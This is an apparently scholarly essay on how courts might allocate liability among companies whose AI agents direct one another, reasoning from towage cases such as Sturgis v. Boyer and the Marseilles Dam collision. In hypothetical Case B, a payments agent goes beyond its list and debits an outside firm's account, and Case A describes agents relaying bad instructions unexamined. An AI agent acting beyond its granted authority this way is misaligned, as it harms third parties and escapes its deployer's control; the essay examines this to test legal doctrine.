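# Allocating Liability Across Chains of AI Agents That Direct One Another

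## How AI agents direct one another, and three accidents to test the law on

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and then carries them out with tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. Companies now often run agents in chains. One agent receives a task, divides it and directs other agents, some of which may belong to different companies, to do the parts. If the chain harms somebody outside it, a court has to decide which of those companies pays.

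Courts have developed three bodies of law from disputes about people and ships that direct one another. Towage law covers tugs and the vessels they move, and liability under it depends a good deal on whose people were in command. The law of agency covers a person who takes on a job for someone else and passes part of it to a sub-agent. Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, pay for another's wrong, and it includes a long line of cases on workers whom one employer lent to another. All three are older than AI agents, so whether any of them fits depends on what happens when one AI agent directs another.

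### How a pipeline runs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), describes an AI agent as a loop. A model produces a plan. Software around the model turns the next step into an action, such as a database query, and feeds the result back to the model, which revises the plan. The loop repeats until the task is done. The software can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next action.

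An orchestrator is an AI agent that can give work to another AI agent. Suppose a company gives one the goal of correcting a quarter's billing errors. The orchestrator's model splits the goal into parts: find the invoices that don't match the orders, work out who owes what, and collect or refund the difference. For each part, the orchestrator picks a worker agent (an AI agent that takes instructions from the orchestrator) and sends it a brief in ordinary language, perhaps with a file attached. The worker agent runs its own loop and returns a result. The orchestrator reads the result, then accepts it, sends a follow-up or tries a different worker agent. The orchestrator, its worker agents and the tools they call make up a pipeline.

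How much of this a human chooses depends on the settings. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the AI developer's instructions to its customers as of November 2026, describes a system in which the customer can list up to twenty worker agents for the orchestrator to use. By default, the orchestrator can also define new agents during the run, and it can write a program that runs many agents in phases. The program starts without an approval step. A customer can tell the orchestrator to wait for approval, but Anthropic warns that nothing enforces the instruction.

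Those worker agents run in the customer's session and share its files and login credentials. Work that crosses from one company to another needs a common format, and a widely backed one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes the exchange. The company that offers a worker agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address, listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. An orchestrator reads the card and, if the skills match the job, sends a task. The worker agent can complete the task, fail at it, reject it, or pause to ask for more information. It returns its output as an "artifact", such as a document or a table of figures.

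The supplier writes the description of its product's skills on the card, and Ghumare remarks that the examples there are closer to sales copy than to documentation. The orchestrator cannot see the other agent's model, tools or plan. Companies like this arrangement because they can cooperate without exposing their internals, but *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists harder assignment of liability among the drawbacks.

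AI agents mostly reach tools through a separate format called the Model Context Protocol. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this split, with A2A used between agents, and adds that worker agents can use A2A to pass subtasks to one another without going through the orchestrator. So a pipeline need not have one agent directing all the others.

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). That figure comes from the project's own host and counts supporters, so it gives little idea of how much work agents actually pass to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) is more specific, reporting live use in financial services and supply chains, and a payments extension from Google Cloud and PayPal, with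 AI agents delegating tasks "without a human brokering the handoff".

In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Anita Srinivasan explains why that phrase should worry lawyers. When an orchestrator picks worker agents from several companies during the run, no human has chosen that combination, and the company that started the orchestrator may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

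### The companies in the chain

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, sorts the companies behind an AI agent by what each of them controls. Cut down to the five that matter most for a pipeline, and with a worker agent's supplier in the place of what IMDA calls a system provider, the list looks like this:

| Company | What it controls | What it does not control |
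|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, stated limits on use | How others adapt the model and instruct it |
| Orchestrator supplier | How the orchestrator routes work, its default permissions, what happens after an error | Which tools and data the customer connects |
| Worker-agent supplier | The worker agent's design and safeguards | How customers use the agent, and the quality of the data they supply |
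| Tool provider | The tool's code, security and access rules | When an AI agent calls the tool, and for what purpose |
| Deployer (the company that puts the pipeline to work for its own purposes) | The choice of task, permissions, human oversight | Design flaws and outages in other companies' products |

One company can hold several of these positions. A position can also be divided. IMDA, for example, separates the supplier that writes orchestration software from the operator that sets its permissions and approval thresholds day to day. The operator may be a third company that sells a managed service.

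The company that hosts the agents is another candidate for liability. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 guide, describes an orchestrator that checks whether each request is in scope and then delegates it to specialist agents, all on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft tells customers in the guide that hosting changes where the code runs, "not who owns the outcome". This is Microsoft's account of its own position, and it does not bind an outsider who sues.

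Contracts connect the companies, but usually only neighbour to neighbour. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, work through a chain in which A engages B and B engages C. A has no contract with C. If C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C. In a long chain Tomašev and colleagues foresee an "accountability vacuum", because nobody can expect the person at the top to audit an agent many steps down. Their remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point at which an AI agent must either assume liability for everything downstream of it or stop and get fresh authority from the human being it works for. (Since an AI agent has no money, "assume" must in practice mean that its supplier does.)

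This might work quite well for the parties inside the chain, but it does little for a stranger. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity, so a firm that never dealt with A, B or C cannot sue on their agreements. It has to rely mainly on tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's authority and under the principal's control. A sub-agent is a person the agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do. Programmers use the same words for software, and Anthropic calls its worker agents "subagents", so readers may assume that agency law already covers these programs.

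Agency law does not apply to AI agents, at least not directly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that a legal agency needs the agreement of both sides, and present AI agents cannot give theirs. The lawyers IMDA brought together started from the simpler objection that an AI agent is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and no court can order it to pay. A judgment against a payments agent would be worth nothing to the victim, and the prospect of one would give no company a reason to take more care. A company or a human being must therefore be liable in the end.

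Courts have already settled disputes over software by examining what the people behind it knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange, Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were void for mistake. The majority held them binding because the relevant knowledge was the programmer's when writing the program, and the programmer had not known of any mistake. That program followed fixed rules, and IMDA acknowledges that it is an open question whether the same method works for an AI agent, which may do things no programmer contemplated.

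A lawyer can apply the old doctrines to a pipeline in two ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is to apply them to the companies. The business that operates a worker agent might be a legal sub-agent even though its software cannot be one, depending on who agreed what with whom. The second is to ask a judge to extend a rule by analogy, treating the orchestrator as if it were a lead tug or a foreman. That argument depends on how the software behaves and who controls it.

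### Some terms from tort law

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it by falling below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Courts generally do not require anyone to have foreseen how the loss would come about. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may never have imagined theft, but could certainly have imagined that a trading agent might lose people money.

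Duty is likely to be the harder element to prove where the loss is only financial, because courts in many countries hesitate to hold defendants liable for careless acts that cost strangers money without injuring anyone or damaging property.

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm and, in product cases, that the product was defective. The classic English example outside product law is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Water burst from a landowner's reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the landowner had to pay without being found at fault. IMDA's group disagreed about whether strict liability should apply to AI agents.

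When more than one defendant is liable for the same loss, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. The defendant that paid can then seek contribution, which means recovering from the others what it paid beyond its own share. If two companies are equally responsible for a $1,000,000 loss and one is bankrupt, the victim can collect the full $1,000,000 from the solvent company, which has little hope of getting half of it back. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim collects $500,000 and bears the rest of the loss.

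### Three accidents

A wholesaler deploys an orchestrator supplied by company O to correct billing errors. During the run, the orchestrator finds and engages a payments agent operated by company S, which gets bank details from a lookup tool provided by company T. The wholesaler has a contract with O but not with S or T, and nobody at the wholesaler picks S or approves the individual debits. The payments agent wrongly debits $1,000,000 from a firm that has no contract with any of them.

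Assume also that by the time anybody notices, the wholesaler no longer has the money and nobody can recover it. If the wholesaler still had it, the firm could demand it back, and there would be much less to argue about.

In Case A, the orchestrator matches a customer's name to an outside firm with a similar name and puts that firm's account on the list it sends to the payments agent. The payments agent carries out the list exactly, and the tool works properly. Under A2A, the payments agent could have rejected the task or paused to ask a question, but it did neither. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to be common because present AI agents comply with any request that does not trigger a safety filter, so each agent in a long chain can pass along a bad instruction without examining it.

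Case B starts from a correct list, but the payments agent goes beyond it. While looking up the listed accounts, it finds the outside firm's account, classes it as a second account of a customer that owes money, and debits it too. Neither the wholesaler's goal nor the orchestrator's instructions called for that, but the orchestrator may have made it possible by granting too broad a permission. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an AI agent delegating work pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. A permission limited to the listed accounts would have blocked the extra debit.

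In Case C, every component works as documented. The orchestrator identifies each customer by the wholesaler's own customer number, as O's manual states. T's tool takes a number and returns the bank details of the business with that number in the national company register, as T's manual states. The payments agent looks up each number it receives and debits the account the tool returns, as S describes. One customer's number with the wholesaler happens to match the outside firm's number in the register, so the payments agent debits the outside firm.

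Engineers recognise this kind of failure as a concern. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) allows that a failure can result from several AI agents each acting reasonably on the information it had. Reid and colleagues warn of failures between companies' agents that no single organisation's controls can address, though they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how such systems fail. In Case C, anyone who read O's manual alongside T's would have seen the mismatch, but nobody had compared them because the pipeline came together during the run.

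## The dominant mind rule: the vessel in command answers for the tow

A tug and the vessel it moves often belong to different owners. If the pair hits a third vessel, that vessel's owner has to work out whom to sue. American courts look for the vessel whose people controlled the operation, which they call the "dominant mind", and presume that its owner should pay.

Admiralty, the branch of law that deals with ships, lets a claimant sue a vessel itself, so judges call a tug negligent or a barge innocent. This is shorthand, because the negligence is always a person's and the vessel's owner pays for it.

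### The tug, the ship and the flour boat

The basic American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sturgis v. Boyer et al.*, from the December term of 1860. Around midday on 15 October 1855, the lighter *Republic*, a small cargo boat full of flour barrels, was heading for a pier on New York's East River. The wind was light, so its crew was rowing at about a mile an hour. The steam tug *Hector* was coming down the river with a much bigger ship, the *Wisconsin*, lashed to its starboard side. The weather was fair, but neither the tug nor the ship had a proper lookout. A spar at the ship's bow caught the lighter's rigging and capsized the boat, spilling the flour into the river.

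The *Wisconsin* was only changing berths, to unload one cargo and take on another. Its own master was ashore, and the mate was the only crew member aboard. The other men on deck, including the one at the wheel, worked for a head stevedore, a contractor the owners had hired to handle the cargo. The tug's master gave all the orders, first from the tug and then, from shortly before the collision, from the ship's quarterdeck. The mate, who was preparing the mooring lines, noticed the lighter first, when one of its men shouted. He told the tug's master, who ordered the engine stopped and reversed, but it was too late.

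The trial court held both the ship and the tug liable. A higher court then dismissed the claim against the ship and held the tug alone liable for $2,364.74. The tug's owner appealed because he thought the ship should pay, and the lighter's owners appealed because they wanted the ship held liable as well.

Their lawyer, Benedict, had quite a good case against the ship. He argued that the whole job was the ship's business and that its owner had hired the tug to help. The ship steered by its own rudder because the tug's was too small to control it. The tug lay low in the water and well behind the ship's bow, so a useful lookout had to stand on the ship. And it was the ship that struck the lighter. If an owner hires a bad anchor, Benedict said, the law does not require the injured party to go after the anchor. The tug's lawyer objected that a small fee for towing should not make the tug an insurer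 of strangers.

The Supreme Court decided the matter by asking who employed whom. A shipowner is liable for a collision because the owner appoints the master, hires the crew and can dismiss them. The *Wisconsin*'s owners had not appointed the *Hector*'s master and could not remove him. They had bought a service from the tug's owners, and the master remained the tug owners' agent even while he stood on the *Wisconsin*'s deck. Benedict's comparison with an anchor fails for the same reason, since a tug comes with a master and crew who work for somebody else.

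Justice Clifford, who wrote the opinion, described three situations:

- Both vessels are liable if the people in charge of each took part in running the operation, and people on both were careless or unskilled.
- The tow alone is liable if the tug merely supplied power and the tow's master and crew had exclusive control of both vessels, provided that the tug was fit for the work.
- The tug alone is liable if, under its own master and crew, it took on an ordinary job of moving a vessel that had neither master nor crew aboard.

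The *Wisconsin*'s move was an ordinary job of that last kind, so the *Hector* had to pay the whole sum. The ship's lawyer had compared his client to the owner of a cargo of timber that stuck out over the side. Clifford similarly wrote that a tow in the *Wisconsin*'s position was no more responsible than "so much freight".

Clifford added that a crew aboard the tow would make no difference, so long as they were not expected to help navigate and were not negligent in staying out of it. But in the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Galatea* (1875), he repeated that the tow's owners must still hire a seaworthy tug and remain liable for their own crew's negligence.

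An 1889 collision on the same river shows how a tow can lose its protection. Two tugs, the *Charm* and the *Starbuck*, were moving the steamship *Niagara*. The master of the *Charm* stood on the *Niagara*'s bridge and gave instructions to the ship's master, who relayed them to his crew. Nobody on the three vessels was keeping a proper lookout as the steamer *Express* approached. The *Starbuck* swung to starboard at the wrong moment, the *Niagara* followed, and the *Express* could not avoid them.

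The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted that the tugs' crews were not the ship's servants, but still held the *Niagara* liable along with the tugs because the ship's own officers had taken part in the mistake. In *The Doris Eckhoff*, the same court had cleared two tows whose crews only obeyed their tugs. It can be hard to tell following orders from taking part in a mistake. The *Niagara*'s master was also following orders, but under the towing arrangement, his crew was expected to help navigate, including by keeping a lookout.

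### The modern American rule

The Fifth Circuit stated the law more recently in *Continental Insurance Company v. L&L Marine Transportation, Incorporated* (2018), an insurance dispute. This federal appeals court covers Louisiana and Texas, and so a great deal of American towing.

The court explained that the dominant mind rule usually applies when a flotilla (the tugs and tows together) damages a third party's property. Courts then typically hold only the tug liable, because it is usually in control and has a duty to navigate with reasonable care. A helper tug that merely follows the lead tug's instructions can escape liability. But the rule is a rebuttable presumption, so a court will drop it if the evidence points elsewhere. A tow or a helper tug may be liable for its own negligence, and the tow is sometimes the dominant mind.

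The Eastern District of Louisiana's *Plains Pipeline, L.P. v. Great Lakes Dredge & Dock Company* (2014) is an example of a dominant tow. Great Lakes had hired two tugs from a towing company, Dawn, to support its dredge *Texas*. In March 2012 the dredge's crew decided to shelter in calmer water. Two of Great Lakes' site managers and the dredge's captain went out in a survey boat, chose a place to anchor and gave its coordinates to the tug captains, who took the dredge there. The dredge's crew then lowered the cutterhead, a digging tool that dredges also use to hold themselves in place. The companies that owned and used an oil pipeline on the seabed said the cutterhead ruptured the pipeline.

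The tugs had supplied the power, so the court presumed that they were the dominant mind. No contract gave control to the dredge, so Dawn had to rebut the presumption with testimony. A site manager, the dredge's captain and a tug captain all testified that Great Lakes' people had chosen the place without the tugs' involvement. The pipeline companies' expert said that the tug captains must have been involved, but he had not inspected the vessels or interviewed anybody aboard. The judge dismissed the claim against Dawn without a trial.

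Choosing the destination mattered in *Plains Pipeline* because the destination was the mistake. Tugs nearly always go where the tow wants to go, and the judge noted that this doesn't make the tow liable when a tug's crew makes foolish choices on the way. If a tug captain had hit a jetty while taking the dredge to the same place, the presumption against the tugs would probably have held.

Sometimes nobody is in overall command. In the Fifth Circuit's *Cenac Towing Company v. Keystone Shipping Company* (1968), a tug with a loaded oil barge was trying to enter the Mississippi at Southwest Pass but was too weak to get over the bar against the current. A second tug, owned by a separate company, came to help. The two began to haul the barge in as the tanker *Perryville* was coming down the Pass. Neither tug had a lookout, and neither relief captain knew of the regulation that forbade them to enter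 with a descending vessel so close. The barge drifted across the channel, and the *Perryville* ran aground to avoid it and was stuck for nine days.

The tanker's people were also at fault because they did not slow down, keep a proper lookout or use radar. The courts divided the damages equally among the two tugs and the tanker. The Fifth Circuit later cited the case as authority that two tugs can share the fault if neither "surrendered command to the other".

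The question before the judges in *Continental* was narrower than their summary of the rule. Three tugs were moving a barge down the Mississippi, with the *Angela Rae* in the lead. One of the assisting tugs, the *Miss Dorothy*, hit the structure that protects a bridge and sank. The *Angela Rae* had an insurance policy that covered damage to its "tow". A lower court had reasoned that the *Miss Dorothy* was the *Angela Rae*'s tow because the lead tug was the dominant mind and was responsible for the *Miss Dorothy*'s safe navigation.

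The appeals court reversed because a tow is a vessel that another vessel pushes or pulls, and none was pushing or pulling the *Miss Dorothy*. Being in charge under tort law did not change the meaning of an ordinary word in a contract. The judges gave the example of a parent who dies while chaperoning a school trip and leaves a life insurance policy that names "my children". The parent may have owed every child on the trip the same duty of care, but only the parent's own children would receive the money.

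They also noted that the lower court's reading led to absurd results, because a tug would become the "tow" of its own tow whenever the tow was the dominant mind. They wrote that liability under the doctrine is "a matter of degree rather than kind". The doctrine helps a court compare how negligent each vessel's people were, and those on an assisting tug could be the more negligent. Since the case was about insurance, these remarks did not decide who was liable for the sinking, but they suggest that American courts assign liability less categorically than the phrase "dominant mind" implies.

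### English and Canadian courts start from the tow

English judges used to start from the opposite assumption, that the tow controls the tug. Under one maxim the tug was the tow's servant, and under another the two vessels were a single ship. In *The Niobe*, from the 1880s, a tug collided with another vessel and sank it. The English Admiralty Court held the ship under tow liable together with the tug, even though the towed ship had not touched anything.

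The dispute over that ship's insurance reached the House of Lords in *M'Cowan v Baine and Johnston* (1891). The policy covered sums that the owners had to pay if the insured ship came "into collision" with another vessel. A majority held that it covered this accident, although only the tug had been in collision. The Fifth Circuit, by contrast, insisted on the physical facts of pushing and pulling, but the *Angela Rae*'s policy was worded differently, so the two decisions do not strictly conflict.

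The older presumption spread to Canada. In the Exchequer Court's *The Actieselskabet against Owners of the Tug "Florence"* (1896), a towed vessel sued its tug for steering a dangerous course. The defence cited *The Niobe* and argued that the pilot on the tow controlled both vessels and should have corrected the tug. The court agreed that the tow has control under an ordinary towing contract, and that the tug is not liable if the tow's pilot carelessly lets the tug go the wrong way.

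The two presumptions probably differ partly because judges had different kinds of towing in mind. Command is normally on the ship when a large ship enters harbour under its own pilot and tugs nudge it into place, but on the tug when a tug takes an engineless barge up a river. The *Wisconsin* was a ship in a harbour, but it was without its master or crew, so its situation was closer to the barge's.

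The English presumption has weakened with time. In *The Seacombe. The Devonshire* (1911), the Court of Appeal held that a tow was not liable for a collision for which its tug and a third vessel were both to blame, and that the tow could recover all of its damages from the third vessel. When the case reached the House of Lords in 1912, Lord Atkinson said that there was no general rule and that whether a tug's crew were the servants of the tow's owners depended on the facts. He described a barge whose owners were exempt from liability because the tug's master controlled the navigation, which left the barge's men unable to avoid a collision. An American court applying *Sturgis* would have reached the same result.

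The Federal Court's *Grieg Shipping A/S v. The Ship "Dubai Fortune"* (2012) shows how Canadian courts now treat the question. In June 2007, two pilots aboard the bulk carrier *Dubai Fortune* were directing three tugs that were helping it into a narrow berth in Vancouver. One of the tugs, the *Tiger Shark 2*, was there to report the ship's progress and carry its mooring lines ashore. Its master was near the end of a twelve-hour shift. When a replacement tug arrived, he left without asking the pilots and took the narrow channel between the *Dubai Fortune* and another ship, the *Star Hansa*, which was berthed. He kept close to another tug's stern to reduce the effect of its wash, but the *Tiger Shark 2* bumped that tug, veered across the channel and hit the *Star Hansa*'s propeller.

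The *Star Hansa*'s owner, Grieg, claimed $2.7 million. The tug company admitted negligence, but Canadian law caps a vessel's liability according to its size, and the cap for a small tug was $500,000. Grieg accepted that limit and sought the rest from the *Dubai Fortune*'s owner. Grieg conceded that the pilots had done nothing wrong. It argued only that the ship's owner was vicariously liable for the tug master's mistake, because the *Dubai Fortune* had been in control of the tug.

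The argument depended on what the tug master had done wrong. Grieg said the tug master had left early without permission, which would put the mistake within the pilots' control, since they decided when a tug could leave. The ship's owner said he had steered badly, which was under his own control. The judge preferred the owner's description. All the witnesses agreed that the pilots gave the assisting tugs only general orders and gave the *Tiger Shark 2* none, and that no pilot tells a tug master how to handle his tug. The pilots had also seen the tug leave and had not called it back. Grieg lost, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Grieg Shipping A/S v. The Ship "Dubai Fortune"* (2013) because there was evidence to support it.

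The judge based the principle on a 1957 English case, *The M.S.C. Panther*, which took a test from disputes over lent workers and applied it to tugs. The court reasoned that a ship's pilot can tell a stern tug to start towing or to tow in a certain direction, but he cannot manage the engines of a vessel three or four hundred feet behind him and mostly out of sight. The tow is therefore liable for mistakes in matters that its pilot was entitled to direct, and the tug's owner is liable for mistakes in handling the tug.

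The old presumption can still decide a case if the evidence is poor. In an earlier Canadian case, *The Delta Pride* (2003), one of two tugs helping a ship out of its berth hit a floating breakwater. Nobody called the tug's captain as a witness. The judge held that the ship had been in control of the tug, partly because nothing had rebutted the presumption. (She also found that the main cause of the damage was the breakwater's poor condition.) Without the captain's testimony, a Louisiana court would have presumed that the tugs were in control.

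### From control to payment

The judges in these cases disagree about where to start, but they rely on much the same reasoning. None of them sets it out in quite this form:

1. Whoever controls an operation can prevent the harm it does.
2. Whoever can prevent a harm should pay for it.
3. So whoever controls an operation should pay for the harm it does.

Each step in this reasoning is weaker than it looks, although the reasoning fits *Sturgis* well. The *Hector*'s master could have posted a lookout on the ship's bow, and he could have stopped earlier.

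Only some kinds of control bring the power to prevent harm. One of the stevedore's men was steering the *Wisconsin*, but he was taking orders, so the Court treated the tug's master as the person in control. In the *Dubai Fortune* case, the pilots had authority over the whole berthing but could not have prevented one tug's misjudged turn behind another's stern, except perhaps by calling the first tug back before it got there. The person who can usually prevent the harm is the one entitled to say how the particular act that caused it is done.

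The drawback of this repair is that the answer now depends on how a court describes the act. "Leaving early" supported holding the ship in Vancouver liable, and "steering too close" supported holding the tug liable. Both descriptions were accurate. The judge had evidence for his choice, but a different judge might have focused on the unauthorised departure and decided the other way without obvious error.

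Control can also shift during a trip or be missing. In *Compania Punta Alta, S. A. v. Dalzell*, the tug captains had made no verbal agreement about who was to command. The pilot on the towed ship was apparently to set the course for the first part of the trip, and the captain of the lead tug for the rest. In *Cenac*, neither tug took command of the other, but either crew could have prevented the grounding by keeping a lookout or knowing the regulation.

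The next step, that whoever can prevent a harm should pay for it, is too broad. The *Wisconsin*'s mate might have seen the lighter in time if he had been watching the river instead of preparing the lines, but the Supreme Court did not blame him, because navigation was not his job. The steamer *Express* had clear weather, plenty of room and a view of the *Niagara* from half a mile away. The Second Circuit still cleared the steamer of fault, though with "considerable hesitation", because the trial judge had found that the vessels would have passed safely if the *Starbuck* had not swung across.

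So the courts ask whether somebody had a duty to prevent the harm, not just the ability, and whether neglect of that duty caused the accident. To find the duty, they look at how people in the trade normally divide the work. Clifford referred to "the usual course of conducting it", and the judge in Vancouver heard at length from pilots and tug masters about what each of them does. The dominant mind rule depends heavily on such customs and would be much harder to apply in a trade that had none.

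Benedict's argument for the lighter's owners can be read as rejecting this whole approach. He argued that the *Wisconsin*'s owner wanted the ship moved and expected to profit from it, and so should bear the risk to strangers, whoever gave the orders. The Court relied on the law of agency in reply and did not discuss who profited. An outsider will often prefer Benedict's principle. Grieg's ship was tied up at its berth when the tug hit it, and because liability followed control of the tug, up to $2.2 million of Grieg's claim went unpaid.

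In *Sturgis*, the tug's master controlled the operation, but his employers had to pay. Holding them liable for his actions requires a further premise, that a company is liable for the people it appoints and can dismiss. The phrase "dominant mind" obscures this step by conflating the vessel, the person in command and the owner.

Control also does not determine how much the owner pays, or to whom. After the tugs were out of the *Plains Pipeline* case, the claims against Great Lakes continued. One claimant was Phillips 66, which used the whole pipeline but did not own it, and wanted the cost of moving its oil by other means. The Fifth Circuit's *Plains Pipeline, L.P. v. Great Lakes Dredge & Dock Company* (2015) rejected that part of its claim under the established rule of American maritime law that a claimant cannot recover financial losses that result from accidental damage to somebody else's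 property.

None of this means that the party in control should pay alone, since several people can carelessly fail to prevent the same accident. The *Niagara*'s owner had to pay along with the tugs although a tug master was giving the instructions, and the *Perryville*'s owner bore a third of the loss although nobody on the tanker had any control over the tugs.

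## When a helper vessel shares the blame, and how much of the flotilla must pay

In American law, a helper tug that merely supplies power under the lead tug's orders is liable only if its own negligence contributed to the accident. A court therefore has to look closely at what the helper's crew did.

### The tug with the broken line

The Louisiana Court of Appeal applied this rule in Judge Reid's opinion in *Department of Highways of Louisiana v. Southern Shipbuilding Corp* (1968). In March 1966, the tug *F. N. Canulette* was taking a barge through a New Orleans canal to a repair yard. The tug's captain had asked another company for help, which sent the *Winnie*. The *Winnie* followed the barge on a single line with its engine idling. The two captains agreed that the *Canulette* was in charge. They also agreed that two blasts of the *Canulette*'s whistle meant the *Winnie* should reverse,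 and one blast meant it should stop its engine.

The current was behind the barge, which began to swing from side to side as it neared a bridge. The *Canulette*'s captain tried to pull it straight, and when that failed, he blew two blasts. The *Winnie* reversed, its line snapped, and the barge hit the bridge. The damage came to $5,612.76 for the bridge and $3,717 for the barge.

The trial judge thought neither captain had taken the situation seriously enough, and he split the loss equally between their companies. The appeal court put all of it on the *Canulette*'s owner, who had complained that the *Winnie*'s line broke and that its captain gave no warning of the swing.

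The court found that neither had made any difference. The *Canulette*'s captain said he gave the order when the barge was about 60 feet from the bridge and moving at about three knots. At that speed it would reach the bridge in about twelve seconds, and the *Winnie* needed at least a minute to stop it. A warning would not have helped either, because the captain had noticed the swing as soon as it started.

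So the court never had to decide whether the *Winnie*'s captain had been careless in choosing his line. A helper's owner is liable only if the helper's crew was careless and their carelessness made a difference. Reid quoted *The Connecticut*, an 1881 U.S. Supreme Court decision that called a helper the "mere servant" of the lead tug. That description fits the *Winnie* well, since its only job was to reverse on command.

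### The flood at Marseilles

The *Loyd Murphy* had far more to do on 18 April 2013, when it helped the *Dale A. Heller* try to push fourteen barges past the Marseilles Dam in Illinois during a record flood. Chief Judge Wood of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, summarised the events in *Alexander v. Ingram Barge Co* (2017).

Boats going down the Illinois River past Marseilles have to enter a canal right beside the dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers runs the dam and controls the water level with eight gates. Opening the gates lets floodwater through, but it also strengthens a cross-current that drags boats away from the canal and towards the dam. River crews describe how far the gates are open by adding up the gaps under all eight.

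Captain Charles White of the *Heller* stopped above the dam on 17 April to wait for the water to fall. His rule of thumb was not to pass with fourteen barges if the gates were open 18 feet or more. That evening the *Loyd Murphy*, heading upriver with fifteen barges under Captain Anthony Ice, tied up alongside. Ingram Barge Company owned the *Heller*, and a separate company, Inland Marine Service, operated the *Loyd Murphy*.

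The river kept rising. By morning, both boats were using most of their power just to hold the 29 barges in place. The crews tied the barges to trees on an island, but the current later tore the trees out of the ground.

That afternoon, people from Ingram, the Corps, the Coast Guard and other organisations agreed on a plan in a conference call. The lockmaster, Larry Rodriguez, would lower the gates from about 70 feet to 16 long enough for the *Heller* to enter the canal. The *Loyd Murphy* and two Corps boats would help keep the tow against the bank. The captains then met to settle the details.

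The *Heller* set off shortly after 5 p.m., and Rodriguez began to lower the gates. At 5:17, Ice said over the radio that he was telling "him" to open them a little more because houses were starting to flood. At about the same time, Jeff Griffin, a Corps crane supervisor aboard the *Loyd Murphy* to pass messages to the dam, phoned Rodriguez and told him to raise the gates. Rodriguez raised them to 88 feet. At 5:33 the tow hit the canal wall and broke apart, and seven barges struck the dam or sank.

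Nobody was injured. *NTSB reports on barge tow allision with Marseilles Dam* (Blenkey, 2014) puts the damage at $3,767,000 for the barges and $50 million for the dam. By the next morning the river was flowing into the town, where it damaged a school and the property of more than two hundred residents. The National Transportation Safety Board thought the accident had probably made the flooding worse, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB cites record high water, poor decisions in Illinois dam/barge accident*, but no court decided that point.

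### Why the court would not clear the helper before trial

The federal government, the school district and many residents brought claims against Inland Marine. The company asked the court to dismiss them without a trial, arguing that the *Loyd Murphy* had only been a helper. Judge Amy St. Eve ruled on the request in April 2016 (*Ingram Barge Company vs. Raymond & Kimberly Daniels*, 2016).

Nobody disputed that Ice and his crew had done more than supply horsepower. Over the two days, they had:

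- joined their barges to the *Heller*'s and called in other boats to help;
- overseen the rigging, including the lines to the trees;
- discussed the situation with managers ashore, made suggestions to White and helped to bring about the captains' meeting;
- handled communications during the trip, positioned the assisting boats around the tow and given them instructions, tasks that White had asked Ice to take on.

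St. Eve rejected the claimants' argument from these facts that the *Loyd Murphy* had been the dominant mind. By custom, command stays with the captain of the vessel being helped, and White had never given it up. He had the final say on whether to go, rejected Ice's suggestion to put the *Loyd Murphy* at the head of the tow, and could have cancelled any order Ice gave to the other boats. Ice gave some orders without asking first, but both captains testified that White was in charge. White had delegated tasks so he could concentrate on steering, and that did not transfer command.

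The judge contrasted *Shaver Transportation Co. v. Alaska Freight Lines*, a 1963 case in which the captain of the assisting boat vetoed the other captain's course and chose one that exposed the barge to a dangerous current. The trial court found that the assisting boat was the dominant mind. The appeals court considered the other boat negligent too, because its captain had done nothing and each captain had assumed the other was in charge.

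The court still refused to dismiss the negligence claims against Inland Marine. A helper must use reasonable care no matter who is in command, and Ice could have been careless in any extra task he took on. The biggest difficulty for Inland Marine was the conflicting testimony about the gates. Griffin testified that Ice had directed him to have them raised. Ice denied it, saying that he had "fumbled" his words on the radio and that Griffin had been "hounding" him about the gates. White did not criticize how Ice handled his boat, but that opinion could not settle whether Ice had helped cause the accident.

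A judge who rules before trial may not decide which witness to believe, so St. Eve refused the request and left the question of Ice's negligence for trial. But she dismissed the claims that the *Loyd Murphy* was unseaworthy, because nobody had offered any evidence for them.

### What the courts decided after the trial

By the time of the trial, Inland Marine had settled with the flood victims. The Corps was immune because a federal statute bars claims over the discretionary decisions of government employees. Only one group of residents still had a claim, against Ingram, and the trial lasted ten days.

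The residents had a reasonable case. Their expert said that such a risky trip needed a written plan and direct contact between White and the lockmaster. White had also heard two worrying radio messages. In the first, Ice reported that the gates were at 76 feet and "going down to 55", well above 16. White replied "Okay" to the second, the message about opening the gates further, and didn't call the dam, though he could have.

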